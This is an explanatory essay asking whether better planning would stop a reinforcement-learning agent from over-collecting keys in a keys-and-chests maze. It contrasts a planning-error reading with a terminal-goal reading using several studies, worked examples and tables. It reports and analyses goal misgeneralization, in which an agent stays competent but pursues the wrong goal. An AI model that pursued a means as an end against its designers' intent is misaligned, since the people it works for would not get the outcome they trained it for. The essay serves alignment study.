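# Would Better Planning Correct an Agent That Over-Pursues a Means to Its Goal?

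## The agent that collected too many keys, and two explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, and a scoring rule produces a number, the reward, when the agent does what its designers intended. Training adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. This shapes its behaviour in the situations that come up during training but doesn't determine what it will do elsewhere. In a new setting, an agent can keep all its skills and still pursue the wrong goal.

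*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moved through a maze and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers put the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Perhaps the agent pursues chests but plans badly, or perhaps training has left it pursuing keys. Better planning would stop the surplus collecting if the first explanation is right, but speed it up if the second is.

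### Rewards, plans and goals

A policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect over a run of the game, with later reward counting for less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) writes it as V(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})], where π is the policy, R is the reward for moving from one state to the next by a given action, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, applied once for each step of delay.

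When each chest gives a reward of 1, the return simplifies to γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + …, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps at which the agent opens its chests. Both the 2022 experiment and its 2025 rebuild set γ to 0.999. A chest opened at step 10 then adds 0.991 to the return, and the same chest opened at step 40 adds 0.962. Taking thirty steps to collect spare keys therefore loses the agent only about 3 per cent of a chest's reward, as long as it still opens the chest before time runs out.

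A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward expected from a situation. It is also called a critic, because many training methods use it to evaluate the policy's actions.

Planning means working out where different courses of action lead before taking one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a program that does this perfectly for their version of the game, to find the best score possible in each maze. For a maze with ten keys and three chests, the program lists all 21,600 orders in which an agent could fetch three keys and open the three chests with a key in hand each time. It measures the walking distances, computes the return of each order and keeps the highest. Few planners can be this thorough. The more usual kind simulates a limited number of steps ahead, its lookahead depth, and then uses a learned value function to produce an end-of-search estimate, which is a score for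 the situation it has reached.

An instrumental subgoal is worth pursuing only because it helps an agent reach something else. A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Under the reward in this game, keys are purely instrumental, since a key is valuable only to the extent that it helps open chests.

Not every early or extra key is a mistake. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a short detour to pick up several keys can help if it delays the next chest slightly but lets the agent open later ones sooner. A surplus key on the shortest route to a chest also takes no extra time to collect. Here, over-collection means spending extra time gathering more keys than can be used to open chests.

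### What the agent did

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019 as a simple way to produce an agent that is competent but aims at the wrong target. Barnett suggested training the agent where chests are plentiful and keys are few. An agent that only pursued keys would still run into chests along the way and score well. The experimenter would then reverse the proportions and observe how the agent behaved. Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, to see which it resembled more.

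Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, one of the arcade-style games in a suite called Procgen, which generates a new layout for every level. In the original, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the player steals a gem from behind a network of coloured locks, with the matching keys scattered around a maze. The adapted version has chests instead of a gem. The agent picks up any key it walks over, and the key goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. Walking into a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

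The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, and was then tested, without further training, on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same. But during training there was always a chest for every key, so the agent could not have learned what to do with surplus keys.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the inventory display in the corner of the screen, which shows pictures of the keys it already holds, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures while a chest remained unopened. Neither explanation fully accounts for this second behaviour. It looks like attraction to keys as such, since miscounting the keys it needed would not send the agent to the corner of the screen. But the agent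 also failed to tell a key from a picture of one, which a competent pursuer of keys would not do.

It is hard to say how often any of this happened. The paper describes the behaviour as routine, illustrates it, and states that its experimental results hold across several random seeds, but it gives no rate of over-collection. Its only measurement for this game is average return over the course of training, which is much lower on the many-keys levels than on the many-chests levels. Low return is consistent with over-collection but does not establish how much of it there was, because an agent can also lose reward by getting stuck, and the number of chests that can be opened may differ between the two kinds of level. The paper also does not include the comparison with two hand-written agents that Barnett had suggested.

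Langosco and colleagues summarize the agent's apparent objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that training may have favoured this objective because keys appeared more often than rewarded chest openings, and collecting them still correlated with reward in the training levels. They add that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, but that for their purposes it is enough that one plausible wrong objective exists.

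This is not quite enough to answer the question about planning, as a comparison with the paper's best-known experiment shows. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Bad planning towards the coin is a strained explanation, because running to the right-hand wall doesn't help an agent get a coin that is in plain view somewhere else. Keys, however, are a means to opening chests, so an agent that pursues chests has a good reason to collect some of them, and its mistake could be in how many it collects.

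The 2025 rebuild supplies part of the missing measurement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a 13-by-13 grid with three keys and ten chests in the ordinary training levels and ten keys and three chests in the test levels. An episode ends after 128 steps, or as soon as the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows. They recorded the average number of keys in the agent's inventory, reasoning that an agent carrying more than three keys in a level with three chests is probably giving keys too much priority. With the standard training method, the failure persisted until about 10 per cent of training levels were of the many-keys kind. The agents handled the ordinary levels well, and the inventory counts rose where the scores fell, so general incompetence is not the explanation. An agent that is after chests and misjudges how many keys it needs would carry too many keys as well, though,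 and an inventory count cannot tell it from an agent that is after keys. (The habit may not be confined to small networks in mazes: in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.)

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Researchers usually classify the keys-and-chests result as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent lacks the skill to reach the intended goal. Two definitions of goal misgeneralization are in use, and they treat a bad planner differently.

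Langosco and colleagues require that the policy earn low reward in the new setting and that its behaviour be goal-directed. They define "goal-directed" by comparing two explanations of the path the agent takes. One treats the path as produced by an agent pursuing some reward function, and averages over many possible reward functions. The other treats it as produced by a device that follows a fixed rule for reacting to observations, and averages over many possible rules. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the agent explanation, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

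They tested this in a simple gridworld by comparing each policy's negative log-probability under the two explanations (lower is better). A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be scored 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so it counts as an agent with the wrong goal. A policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random when off it scored 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, so it counts as a device. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they judged the keys-and-chests agent by watching it play.

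The agent very likely meets this definition, since a reward for keys would lead it to tour all the keys in a maze. But the definition depends only on the agent's path, so an agent that pursued chests but misjudged when to stop collecting keys could take the same path and receive the same label.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count a model as capable of a task if it could be tuned to do the task well quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its untuned behaviour fits some other goal instead. If the model lacks those capabilities, the failure is a capability failure. They call this definition of capability provisional, and they do not require the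 model to represent a goal internally or to desire it.

Suppose someone trains the 2022 agent briefly on a handful of many-keys levels. It can already walk the maze, pick up keys and open chests. It still has to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain and judge whether another key is worth the detour, which is a planning skill. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, if the agent starts doing this after a few examples, it was capable all along and the failure was goal misgeneralization. But if it needs about as much training as a new agent would, the failure was one of capability. The label therefore depends on how well the agent could plan, which we can't tell just by watching it gather keys.

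The answer also depends heavily on what one lists as a capability. Shah and colleagues describe a game they devised in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it went on capably collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The capabilities they list for this game are collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters. A similar list for keys and chests would be just as short, and the agent would have every capability on it. Much of the disagreement is about whether knowing when to stop belongs on the list as a separate skill.

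Even a successful tuning test would not settle which explanation is correct. An agent that pursues chests but miscounts might learn to count after a few examples. It would then pass as capable, and its original failure would be classified as goal misgeneralization, even though it never pursued keys for their own sake. Because the labels do not correspond exactly to the two explanations, it is better to state the explanations directly.

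### Two readings and what each predicts

The agent may be making a planning error, in which case it pursues chests but misjudges how many keys it needs or when to stop collecting them. Or keys may have become a terminal goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake.

In a level from the 2025 rebuild with ten keys and three chests, all within reach, the agent's planning could improve while whatever it pursues stays the same. If it pursues chests, it should then behave more like the exhaustive program described above, and its over-collection should fall towards zero. It would fetch three keys by the quickest route, take a fourth only if one lay on the way, and open the three chests.

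If the agent pursues keys, better planning makes its over-collection faster and more complete, because it can find a shorter route to all ten. The agent also has a reason to put off the third chest, because opening it ends the episode and puts any remaining keys out of reach. A poor planner might open that chest early by accident, and so do what its designers wanted, but a good planner would not.

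The agent's goal could also be a mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model the wrong goal as one that gives a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. An agent with this goal would willingly open chests once it had collected the keys, so "sometimes visiting chests" would describe it fairly well.

The same two readings have been given for another of Shah and colleagues' games, in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees that grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent chops nearly all of them down before it learns restraint. Shah and colleagues analyse this as a misgeneralized goal of chopping as fast as possible. One participant in the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* gives the planning-error reading, attributing the behaviour to the simplicity of the learner and suggesting that a more sophisticated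 intelligence might have had more foresight.

The 2022 experiment cannot be used to decide between the predictions, because it did not vary the strength of planning. The agent had no obvious planning part to strengthen. Langosco and colleagues used a feedforward network, which maps the current screen image to an action in a single pass, with no memory of earlier frames and no explicit search through possible futures. A critic shared part of the network and guided the training, but it did not choose the moves, and in CoinRun the critic and the policy favoured different things. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses the case of a network that has learned to run its own optimization process. Their agent over-collected at one fixed level of skill, whatever planning that involved, and both readings predict that behaviour at that level.

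## The planning-error reading: a better planner stops collecting spare keys

On the planning-error reading, the agent learned something true about its training levels and kept applying it where it was no longer true. Nobody seems to have defended this reading of the keys-and-chests result at length, but its parts appear separately in general arguments about means and ends and in a few comments under online posts. Together they make a better case than the lack of an advocate would suggest.

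### An estimate that was right in training

During training, there were always at least as many chests left as keys the agent held, and a short delay in opening a chest lost the agent very little reward. Each key was therefore worth almost exactly one chest, so an agent that expected about one unit of reward per key would have been nearly right every time.

If we ignore the discount, the correct estimate is the number of keys the agent can get or the number of chests it can still open, whichever is smaller. The 2022 training levels never had more keys than chests, so counting the keys always gave the correct estimate. In a test level with ten keys and three chests, counting the keys gives ten, but the correct estimate is three. Training did nothing to favour the correct rule, and counting the keys is simpler because it involves only one kind of object.

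Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar point about goals. They classify most levels with three keys and ten chests as approximately "non-distinguishing", because an agent that also valued keys for themselves would behave much like one that valued only chests. It would collect keys somewhat too early but still open the chests. An agent that valued only chests but overestimated how useful keys were would be just as hard to detect in these levels.

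Learned estimates do go out of date in this way. In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. The coin had always been at the end during training, so the critic could estimate value well from closeness to the end alone. This critic did not choose the agent's moves, so the result is evidence about how value functions fail, but only indirect evidence about why the other agent collected keys.

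### Why an agent should drop a useless means

Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it's gone. The trip was only a way to get chocolate. The Arbital entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* adds that an event's instrumental value depends on the future it leads to, or that someone expects it to lead to. So a key can lose its instrumental value without changing, if there is no longer a chest for it to open.

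In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the fullest recent account of how means differ from ends. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa powder. This person cares about getting cocoa "exactly insofar as it helps me bake the cake", so the errand has unstated limits. Breaking the eggs in the rush to the shop would defeat its purpose, though the eggs no longer matter once the cake is finished.

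Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss keys and chests, but their argument easily extends to them. An agent that fetches keys to open chests should avoid wasting anything else that opening chests requires, including time. A detour for a fourth key in a level with three chests wastes time without helping the agent open more chests.

One reply to Wentworth and Lorell suggests that an agent with too many decisions to optimize at once could give each resource an internal price, look for local improvements at those prices, and then update them. In a training level, the price of a key would be close to one chest. Where keys are in surplus, the price should fall to about zero, because another key would not let the agent open any more chests. On the planning-error reading, the agent is still using the price from training.

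### Two explanations from online discussions

A commenter on Barnett's original proposal predicted that the agent would be more likely to over-collect keys if it could see only a 5-by-5 patch of the maze around it. An agent that sees the whole maze can learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which still works when keys are plentiful. An agent with a narrow view has to explore, so its best rule in training is to take any key it sees and to open any chest it sees while holding a key. On a level with many keys, this rule would fill the agent's inventory, though it would still open any chest it came across.

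Taking every visible key could be a sensible way for such an agent to pursue chests. It cannot see how many chests are left, and a key it passes up may be hard to find again.

This explanation does not fit the agents that researchers tested. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen games, describes a restricted view in Heist only in a variant for testing memory. Langosco and colleagues instead used the "hard" setting, with a network that had no memory. In the 2025 rebuild, the agent's input is a 15-by-15 grid with five layers for the walls, the agent, the unopened chests, the uncollected keys and the inventory. The network receives everything it needs to compare keys with chests, but the agent still collects too many keys, so a narrow view is not necessary for over-collection. A network can ignore part of its input and might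 then behave as if its view were narrow, but neither experiment tested for this.

The second suggestion came in 2021, when the results first appeared online. A reader wondered whether the agent's rule was to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That rule fits what the 2022 agent did.

Following the rule would also have done little harm in training, where the agent needed all the keys anyway. The rule doesn't require counting or comparing distances. An agent that followed it would be aiming at chests the whole time, but taking the steps in a bad order.

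The same reader asked whether the agent went on to open the chests when it didn't get stuck trying to reach the pictures in its inventory. This matters because an agent that cared only about keys would have no reason to head for a chest after picking up the last key. The paper does not report how often the agent opened the chests in those cases, and even a clear yes would not rule out a mixed goal.

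### A worked example with one chest

A small example shows what deeper planning does to an outdated estimate. An agent stands in a corridor holding one key. A chest is three steps to its right, and spare keys lie one, two and three steps to its left. Opening the chest pays 1. Each step multiplies the value of a later reward by 0.9, which is a much heavier discount than the experiments used and makes the differences easier to see. (The discount here includes the step that opens the chest, unlike in the return formula given earlier. The switching depths in the table below are the same either way.)

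If the agent goes straight to the chest, it earns 0.9³ = 0.729. Collecting all the spare keys first takes three steps out and six steps back, so the chest is then worth only 0.9⁹ = 0.387. A planner that followed both plans to the end and counted only the reward from the chest would open the chest first.

Now suppose the planner looks ahead a fixed number of steps, then adds an estimate of 0.5 for each key it would hold at the end of the search, discounted to the present. With a lookahead depth of 6, the keys-first plan ends back at the starting point with four keys and an unopened chest, and scores 0.9⁶ × 4 × 0.5 = 1.063. The chest-first plan opens the chest, uses up its key, and scores 0.729, so the planner goes for the keys.

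At depth 7, the chest-first plan is long enough to open the chest and then walk back to the nearest spare key, so it scores 0.729 + 0.9⁷ × 0.5 = 0.968. The keys-first plan still has four keys, but one more step of discounting lowers its score to 0.957. The planner now narrowly prefers the chest. If the estimate is 1 per key, which is closer to what a key was worth in training, the planner does not switch until depth 9.

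| Lookahead depth | Chest first, 0.5 per key | Keys first, 0.5 per key | Chest first, 1 per key | Keys first, 1 per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.729 | 1.063 | 0.729 | 2.126 |
| 7 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 1.207 | 1.913 |
| 8 | 1.159 | 0.861 | 1.590 | 1.722 |
| 9 | 1.310 | 0.969 | 1.891 | 1.550 |

Plans that take one or two spare keys before the chest never beat the better of these two.

The estimate is wrong because it counts the same chest several times. Four keys at 0.5 each come to 2, but the corridor contains only one chest, worth 1. Arbital warns that adding up instrumental values can count the same value more than once.

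Deeper search helps because the score includes the chest's reward once the search reaches the chest, and each extra step reduces the weight of the estimate. But it corrects the agent's choice only when it is deep enough to outweigh the estimate. The planner prefers to collect the keys at every depth from 1 to 6, so an experimenter who increased the depth from 2 to 5 would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the agent wanted keys for their own sake.

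The calculation so far assumes that the planner sticks to its first plan. If it makes a new plan after every step, still with an estimate of 0.5 per key, its behaviour changes more gradually:

- With a depth of 4 or less, it takes all three spare keys. The chest is then six steps away, beyond its lookahead, so every plan that keeps the four keys scores the same and the planner has no reason to go back.
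- With a depth of 6, it takes two spare keys and then turns round to open the chest.
- With a depth of 7, it goes straight to the chest.

A short-sighted planner that pursues chests can therefore leave a chest unopened after collecting every key, just as an agent that pursues keys might.

Even at depth 7, the planner still prefers a plan that goes back for one of the useless spare keys after the only chest is open. If the episode continued, the agent would collect all three. Deeper search would change the order of events and bring the reward six steps sooner, but the agent would collect the same number of spare keys. An experimenter would need to record when the agent picked up each key, as well as how many.

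Under the ending rule in the rebuild by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent could not collect more keys after opening the chest, so the chest-first plan would be worth 0.729 at any depth from 3 upwards. The planner would compare this with the estimated value of holding four keys and leaving the chest closed. It would switch to the chest-first plan at depth 10 if the estimate were 0.5 per key, and at depth 17 if it were 1 per key.

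The discount matters even more. With the experiments' actual discount factor of 0.999, the same ending rule and an estimate of 0.5 per key, discounting alone would reverse the choice only at depth 696, beyond the rebuild's limit of 128 steps. The planner would have to look ahead to the time limit, where unused keys would have earned nothing.

At that discount, the two plans are worth 0.997 and 0.991, so a very small error in estimating those values could change which plan the agent chooses. Langosco and colleagues note that collecting all the keys first does not change the total reward for the episode, only its discounted value. An agent that pursues chests can therefore easily make the mistake of collecting too many keys, and it usually gains little by correcting it.

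A better value estimate would work as well as deeper search. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a planner with an exact value function needs to look only one step ahead to act optimally. In the corridor with one chest, an exact estimate would score a step to the right at 0.729 and a step to the left at 0.590, however many keys lay to the left. With approximate values, deeper search usually helps in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

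How much harm such errors do depends on the problem. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) measured this for a program that picks teams in multiplayer battle games, by replacing the learned values in its search with the true ones. The search did 1.6 points better in the main set of simulated worlds, with a range from almost nothing to 6 points. The errors made the program miss good moves but did not systematically inflate its estimates of success. An outdated estimate of the value of keys is a more harmful kind of error, because it always favours plans that end with more keys.

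### Does the agent judge plans by chests at all?

The planner in the corridor knows that opening a chest gives a reward of 1. Only its end-of-search estimate is wrong, and deeper search replaces part of that estimate with rewards it scores correctly. If it scored keys as rewards in themselves, better planning could make matters worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this for a simple three-state problem.

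The weakest premise of the planning-error reading is that the agent has a final goal to check its plans against. Another reply to Wentworth and Lorell describes "forward-checking", in which an agent checks whether an action that serves a subgoal conflicts with its final goal. The commenter expects this to be fairly common when planning is simple, and a maze with three chests is simple enough for a program to search exhaustively. But the commenter adds that forward-checking requires a final goal. An agent can discover that spare keys are useless for opening chests only if opening chests plays some part in how it evaluates its plans.

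Training does not guarantee that a better planner will stop collecting spare keys. The reward came only from chests, but a tendency to approach keys would have earned reward whether or not the network represented keys as a means of opening chests. A participant in another online discussion distinguishes subgoals that people adopt by thinking about what would bring them money or status from those that a desire for money or status has reinforced over time. The first kind should disappear when they stop being useful, but the second may persist even if the original desire changes. Trial-and-error training seems more likely to produce the second kind.

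The agent opens chests, but this is weak evidence for the premise, because a network that had learned separate tendencies to approach keys and chests would open them too.

In the 2025 rebuild, however, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents only on levels with ten keys and three chests. In a less noticed result, these were the only agents in their keys-and-chests experiments that failed to perform well on the ordinary levels, with three keys and ten chests. An agent that could work out which chests its keys would open should be able to handle both kinds of level. These agents seem to have learned habits suited to their training levels. That supports the idea of an outdated rule, but it counts against the idea that the agent checks its rule by working out how many chests it will open. The evidence is not decisive, since a network can do badly on unfamiliar levels for many reasons.

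A defender of the planning-error reading would have to attribute two separate errors to the agent, overestimating the value of keys and mistaking pictures for keys, to explain why it tries to collect the pictures in its inventory. Correcting the first error would not fix the second.

The premise could also fail for an agent that really does plan by counting chests, because its predictions of what its actions will lead to can go out of date, just as its estimates can. If it learned in training that there is usually another chest near each key, then on a level with many keys it might expect chests that do not exist. Looking further ahead would make this planning error worse by adding more of these imaginary chests to the score of the keys-first plan, and the agent would over-collect more confidently than before. This is less likely when the whole maze is visible.

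## The terminal-goal reading: a better planner collects keys faster

The planning-error reading is right only if the agent judges its plans by the chests they would open. On the terminal-goal reading, the agent judges them by the keys they would collect, so looking further ahead only helps it find more keys. Nothing in the designers' reward favoured judging plans by keys, so anyone who holds this reading has to explain how an agent could come to do it.

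### How training can turn a means into an end

Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were common in training and coincided with reward. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since it strengthens behaviour that comes before a reward, and the agent always picked up a key before opening a chest.

The critic gives the agent a second way to come to value keys. Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* compares value functions with what psychologists call secondary rewards, signals that become rewarding because they predict another reward. When the agent picks up a key, the critic's estimate rises, which can reinforce the pick-up long before a chest opens. In animals, secondary rewards fade unless they keep occurring with the original reward. The value the 2022 agent placed on keys had no chance to fade this way, because training stopped before the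 agent encountered a surplus of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mixed goal that gives an agent 1 − η for each key and η for each chest. In training levels with three keys and ten chests, the most the agent can do is collect three keys and open three chests, which is worth 3(1 − η) + 3η = 3, whatever η is. If we ignore the discount, the same behaviour is best whether the agent puts 1 per cent of its weight on chests or 99 per cent. An agent that valued only keys would do worse, since it would have no reason to use the last keys it collected. Training therefore favours some weight on chests but hardly determines how much.

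On a level with spare keys, the weight the agent puts on keys matters a great deal. Suppose the agent holds three keys, three chests are still closed, and a spare key lies on a ten-step detour. At the experiments' discount of 0.999, delaying three chests by ten steps lowers their total value by about 3 per cent of one chest's reward. An agent with the mixed goal would take the detour if it put more than about 3 per cent of its weight on keys and had time to spare.

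### Why a limited agent can do better with the wrong goal

So far this explains why training might tolerate a goal of keys. Singh and colleagues supply a reason why it might favour one. They separate the designer's reward, which scores the agent's whole life, from the internal reward that the agent tries to maximize. The best internal reward R* is the one that leads a given agent, with its particular limits, to the highest designer's score:

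R* = arg max_R E[U(h) | the agent acts on internal reward R]

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does, and U(h) is the designer's total for that history. The designer's own reward is one of the candidates for R, so the best internal reward does at least as well, and for a limited agent it can do much better.

In one of their experiments, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always held food. After the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped, and the box then stayed open until it closed at random. The designer scored the agent by the number of meals it ate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 internal reward functions on a simple trial-and-error learner. The best one for a lifetime of 10,000 steps gave 0.3 or 0.7 for eating, depending on the state of the boxes, but it also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for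 having just opened a box. It led to more meals than any function that rewarded only eating.

Opening a box is a means to food, much as a key is a means to a chest. Some reward for opening boxes helped, but agents with some of the other internal rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time and didn't take the time to eat. This is close to over-collection, because they pursued the means at the expense of the end.

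*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varied the planning depth directly. The agent was a bird on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird learned the rules of the grid from experience. It planned by adding up the rewards it expected over a fixed number of steps, with no estimate of rewards beyond them, and chose at random between equally good actions. The longest trip to a worm needed a lookahead of 8, so a shallower planner was sometimes too far from the worm to take it into account.

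The internal reward combined a term for eating with a term for novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Sorg and colleagues found the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9 and measured how many worms the bird ate over 200,000 steps.

At planning depth 0, the bird moved at random, so its reward made no difference. From depth 8, it could plan a route to any worm, and no internal reward could improve on the designer's. At depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal because it made the bird search systematically when it could not plan a route to the worm. At some depths, it helped at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead. The substitute goal helped middling planners most and very good planners not at all. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for limits other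 than planning depth.

This evidence is only suggestive for keys and chests, partly because novelty isn't an object the bird can hoard. The paper gives the scores at each depth but not the weights, so it doesn't show how the best balance between eating and novelty shifted as planning improved. No one tested a reward tuned for a shallow planner on a deeper one. We can still infer that adding a reward for novelty at depth 8 would either leave the number of worms unchanged or reduce it, because the designer's reward already produces the best possible behaviour at that depth.

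Limited perception, like limited lookahead, can make the right goal a bad one to have. Singh and colleagues used the same grid with a bird that planned without any depth limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. Rewarded for eating alone, the bird ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. The planning bird had learned to expect food wherever it had found food before, and it got stuck. With the best internal reward, which weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, it ate about 409. This is also a reason not to expect too much from better planning on the other reading, since unlimited planning towards the right goal did worse here than moving at random.

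Evolution offers a parallel, since animals value food and sex as well as the descendants these tend to produce. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that valuing descendants alone would work best for an agent that fully understood the world, but that valuing intermediate things helps an agent that doesn't. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) repeats their example of people who remain afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. On the terminal-goal reading, the agent would likewise remain drawn to a useless key even with better information. The parallel is loose, because evolution shapes rewards from which each animal then learns, whereas training adjusted the keys agent's policy directly and may never have produced a separate internal reward.

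### Giving the same goal to a more capable agent

Sorg's experiment comes closest to showing what happens when an agent outgrows its internal reward. The agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and use it as bait to catch a fish, worth 1. Fishing was much harder to learn, because the agent had to carry the worm all the way without eating it. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lives of different lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

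The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In lives between that length and 25,000 steps, it had too little time left to benefit from the skill, and the best internal reward strongly favoured eating worms and penalized eating fish. In lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured eating fish and penalized eating worms. An agent with the reward tuned for 25,000 steps soon settled into eating worms at a steady rate. The agent with the reward tuned for 26,000 steps started slowly but had overtaken it by step 26,000. A goal that suited a short life therefore held the agent back in a longer one. The agent was given more time to learn rather than more lookahead, so the result supports the inference about planning but doesn't establish it.

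A small example isolates the effect of lookahead. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake stands in a corridor, with one key two steps to its left and three more keys three, four and five steps to its right. Each key is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the agent can take five steps. It replans after every step and moves at random when no key is within its lookahead.

| Lookahead depth | Value of going left | Value of going right | Keys collected in five steps |
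|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 on average |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.98 | 3 |

The depth-2 planner takes the single key on the left and then has too little time to reach the others. The depth-5 planner goes right and collects the group of three. If none of these keys could open a chest, the better planner would just collect more useless keys. Deeper planning doesn't always collect more keys, however. The depth-1 planner wanders and finds the group of three by chance one time in four, so on average it collects more than the depth-2 planner.

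In the one-chest corridor described earlier, deeper search eventually sent the agent to the chest. The difference lies in where the keys enter the calculation, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, make it exact. Suppose a planner looks H steps ahead and then adds an end-of-search estimate L. They prove that its plans rank in the same order as if it had no such estimate but received, at each step from state s to state s′, an extra reward of γL(s′) − L(s). Over a whole plan these extra rewards cancel, except for the first and last terms:

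total = discounted reward along the way + γ^H L(s_H) − L(s₀)

The starting term L(s₀) is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the choice. A key that counts only in the estimate is therefore counted once, at the end of the search, with a weight γ^H that shrinks as the search deepens. A key that counts as a reward adds its value at the step when the agent picks it up, and no later term takes that value away. Deeper search therefore makes keys matter less when they count only in the estimate, but finds more opportunities to collect them when they count as rewards.

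The same paper also weakens one argument for the terminal-goal reading. When limited depth is a planner's only fault, an exact end-of-search estimate corrects it completely, and a substitute goal adds nothing. Substitute goals have an advantage when the planner makes other errors, such as those from judging its options by a few random samples. In training, the estimate of one chest per key was nearly exact, so an agent that could learn it would have had little need to adopt keys as a goal.

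### How small a mixture is enough

An agent might pursue mostly chests and only slightly keys, and it is tempting to think that a slight error in its goal would do slight harm. Marklund and colleagues show that this can be badly wrong. Their example has three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
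- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number, M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

The paper's example uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends 15 steps on average in the common state and one in each of the other two, so it earns 20 − 1 = 19 per 17-step lap, or about 1.12 per step. This is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

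A state's value, as opposed to its reward, is how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there onwards. If we set the common state's value to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.88. The instrumental goal comes one step earlier and has a value of 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76. It has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's.

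Marklund and colleagues say a reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if it equals (1 − β) × reward + β × value, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. An agent that maximizes this mixture will stay at the instrumental goal if 17 steps there give more total reward than one lap. If the mixture assigns 0 to the common state, this happens when it assigns the instrumental goal more than one sixteenth of what it assigns the terminal goal.

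| What the agent maximizes | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average from moving on | Average from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| Mixture with β = 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Mixture with β = 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 |

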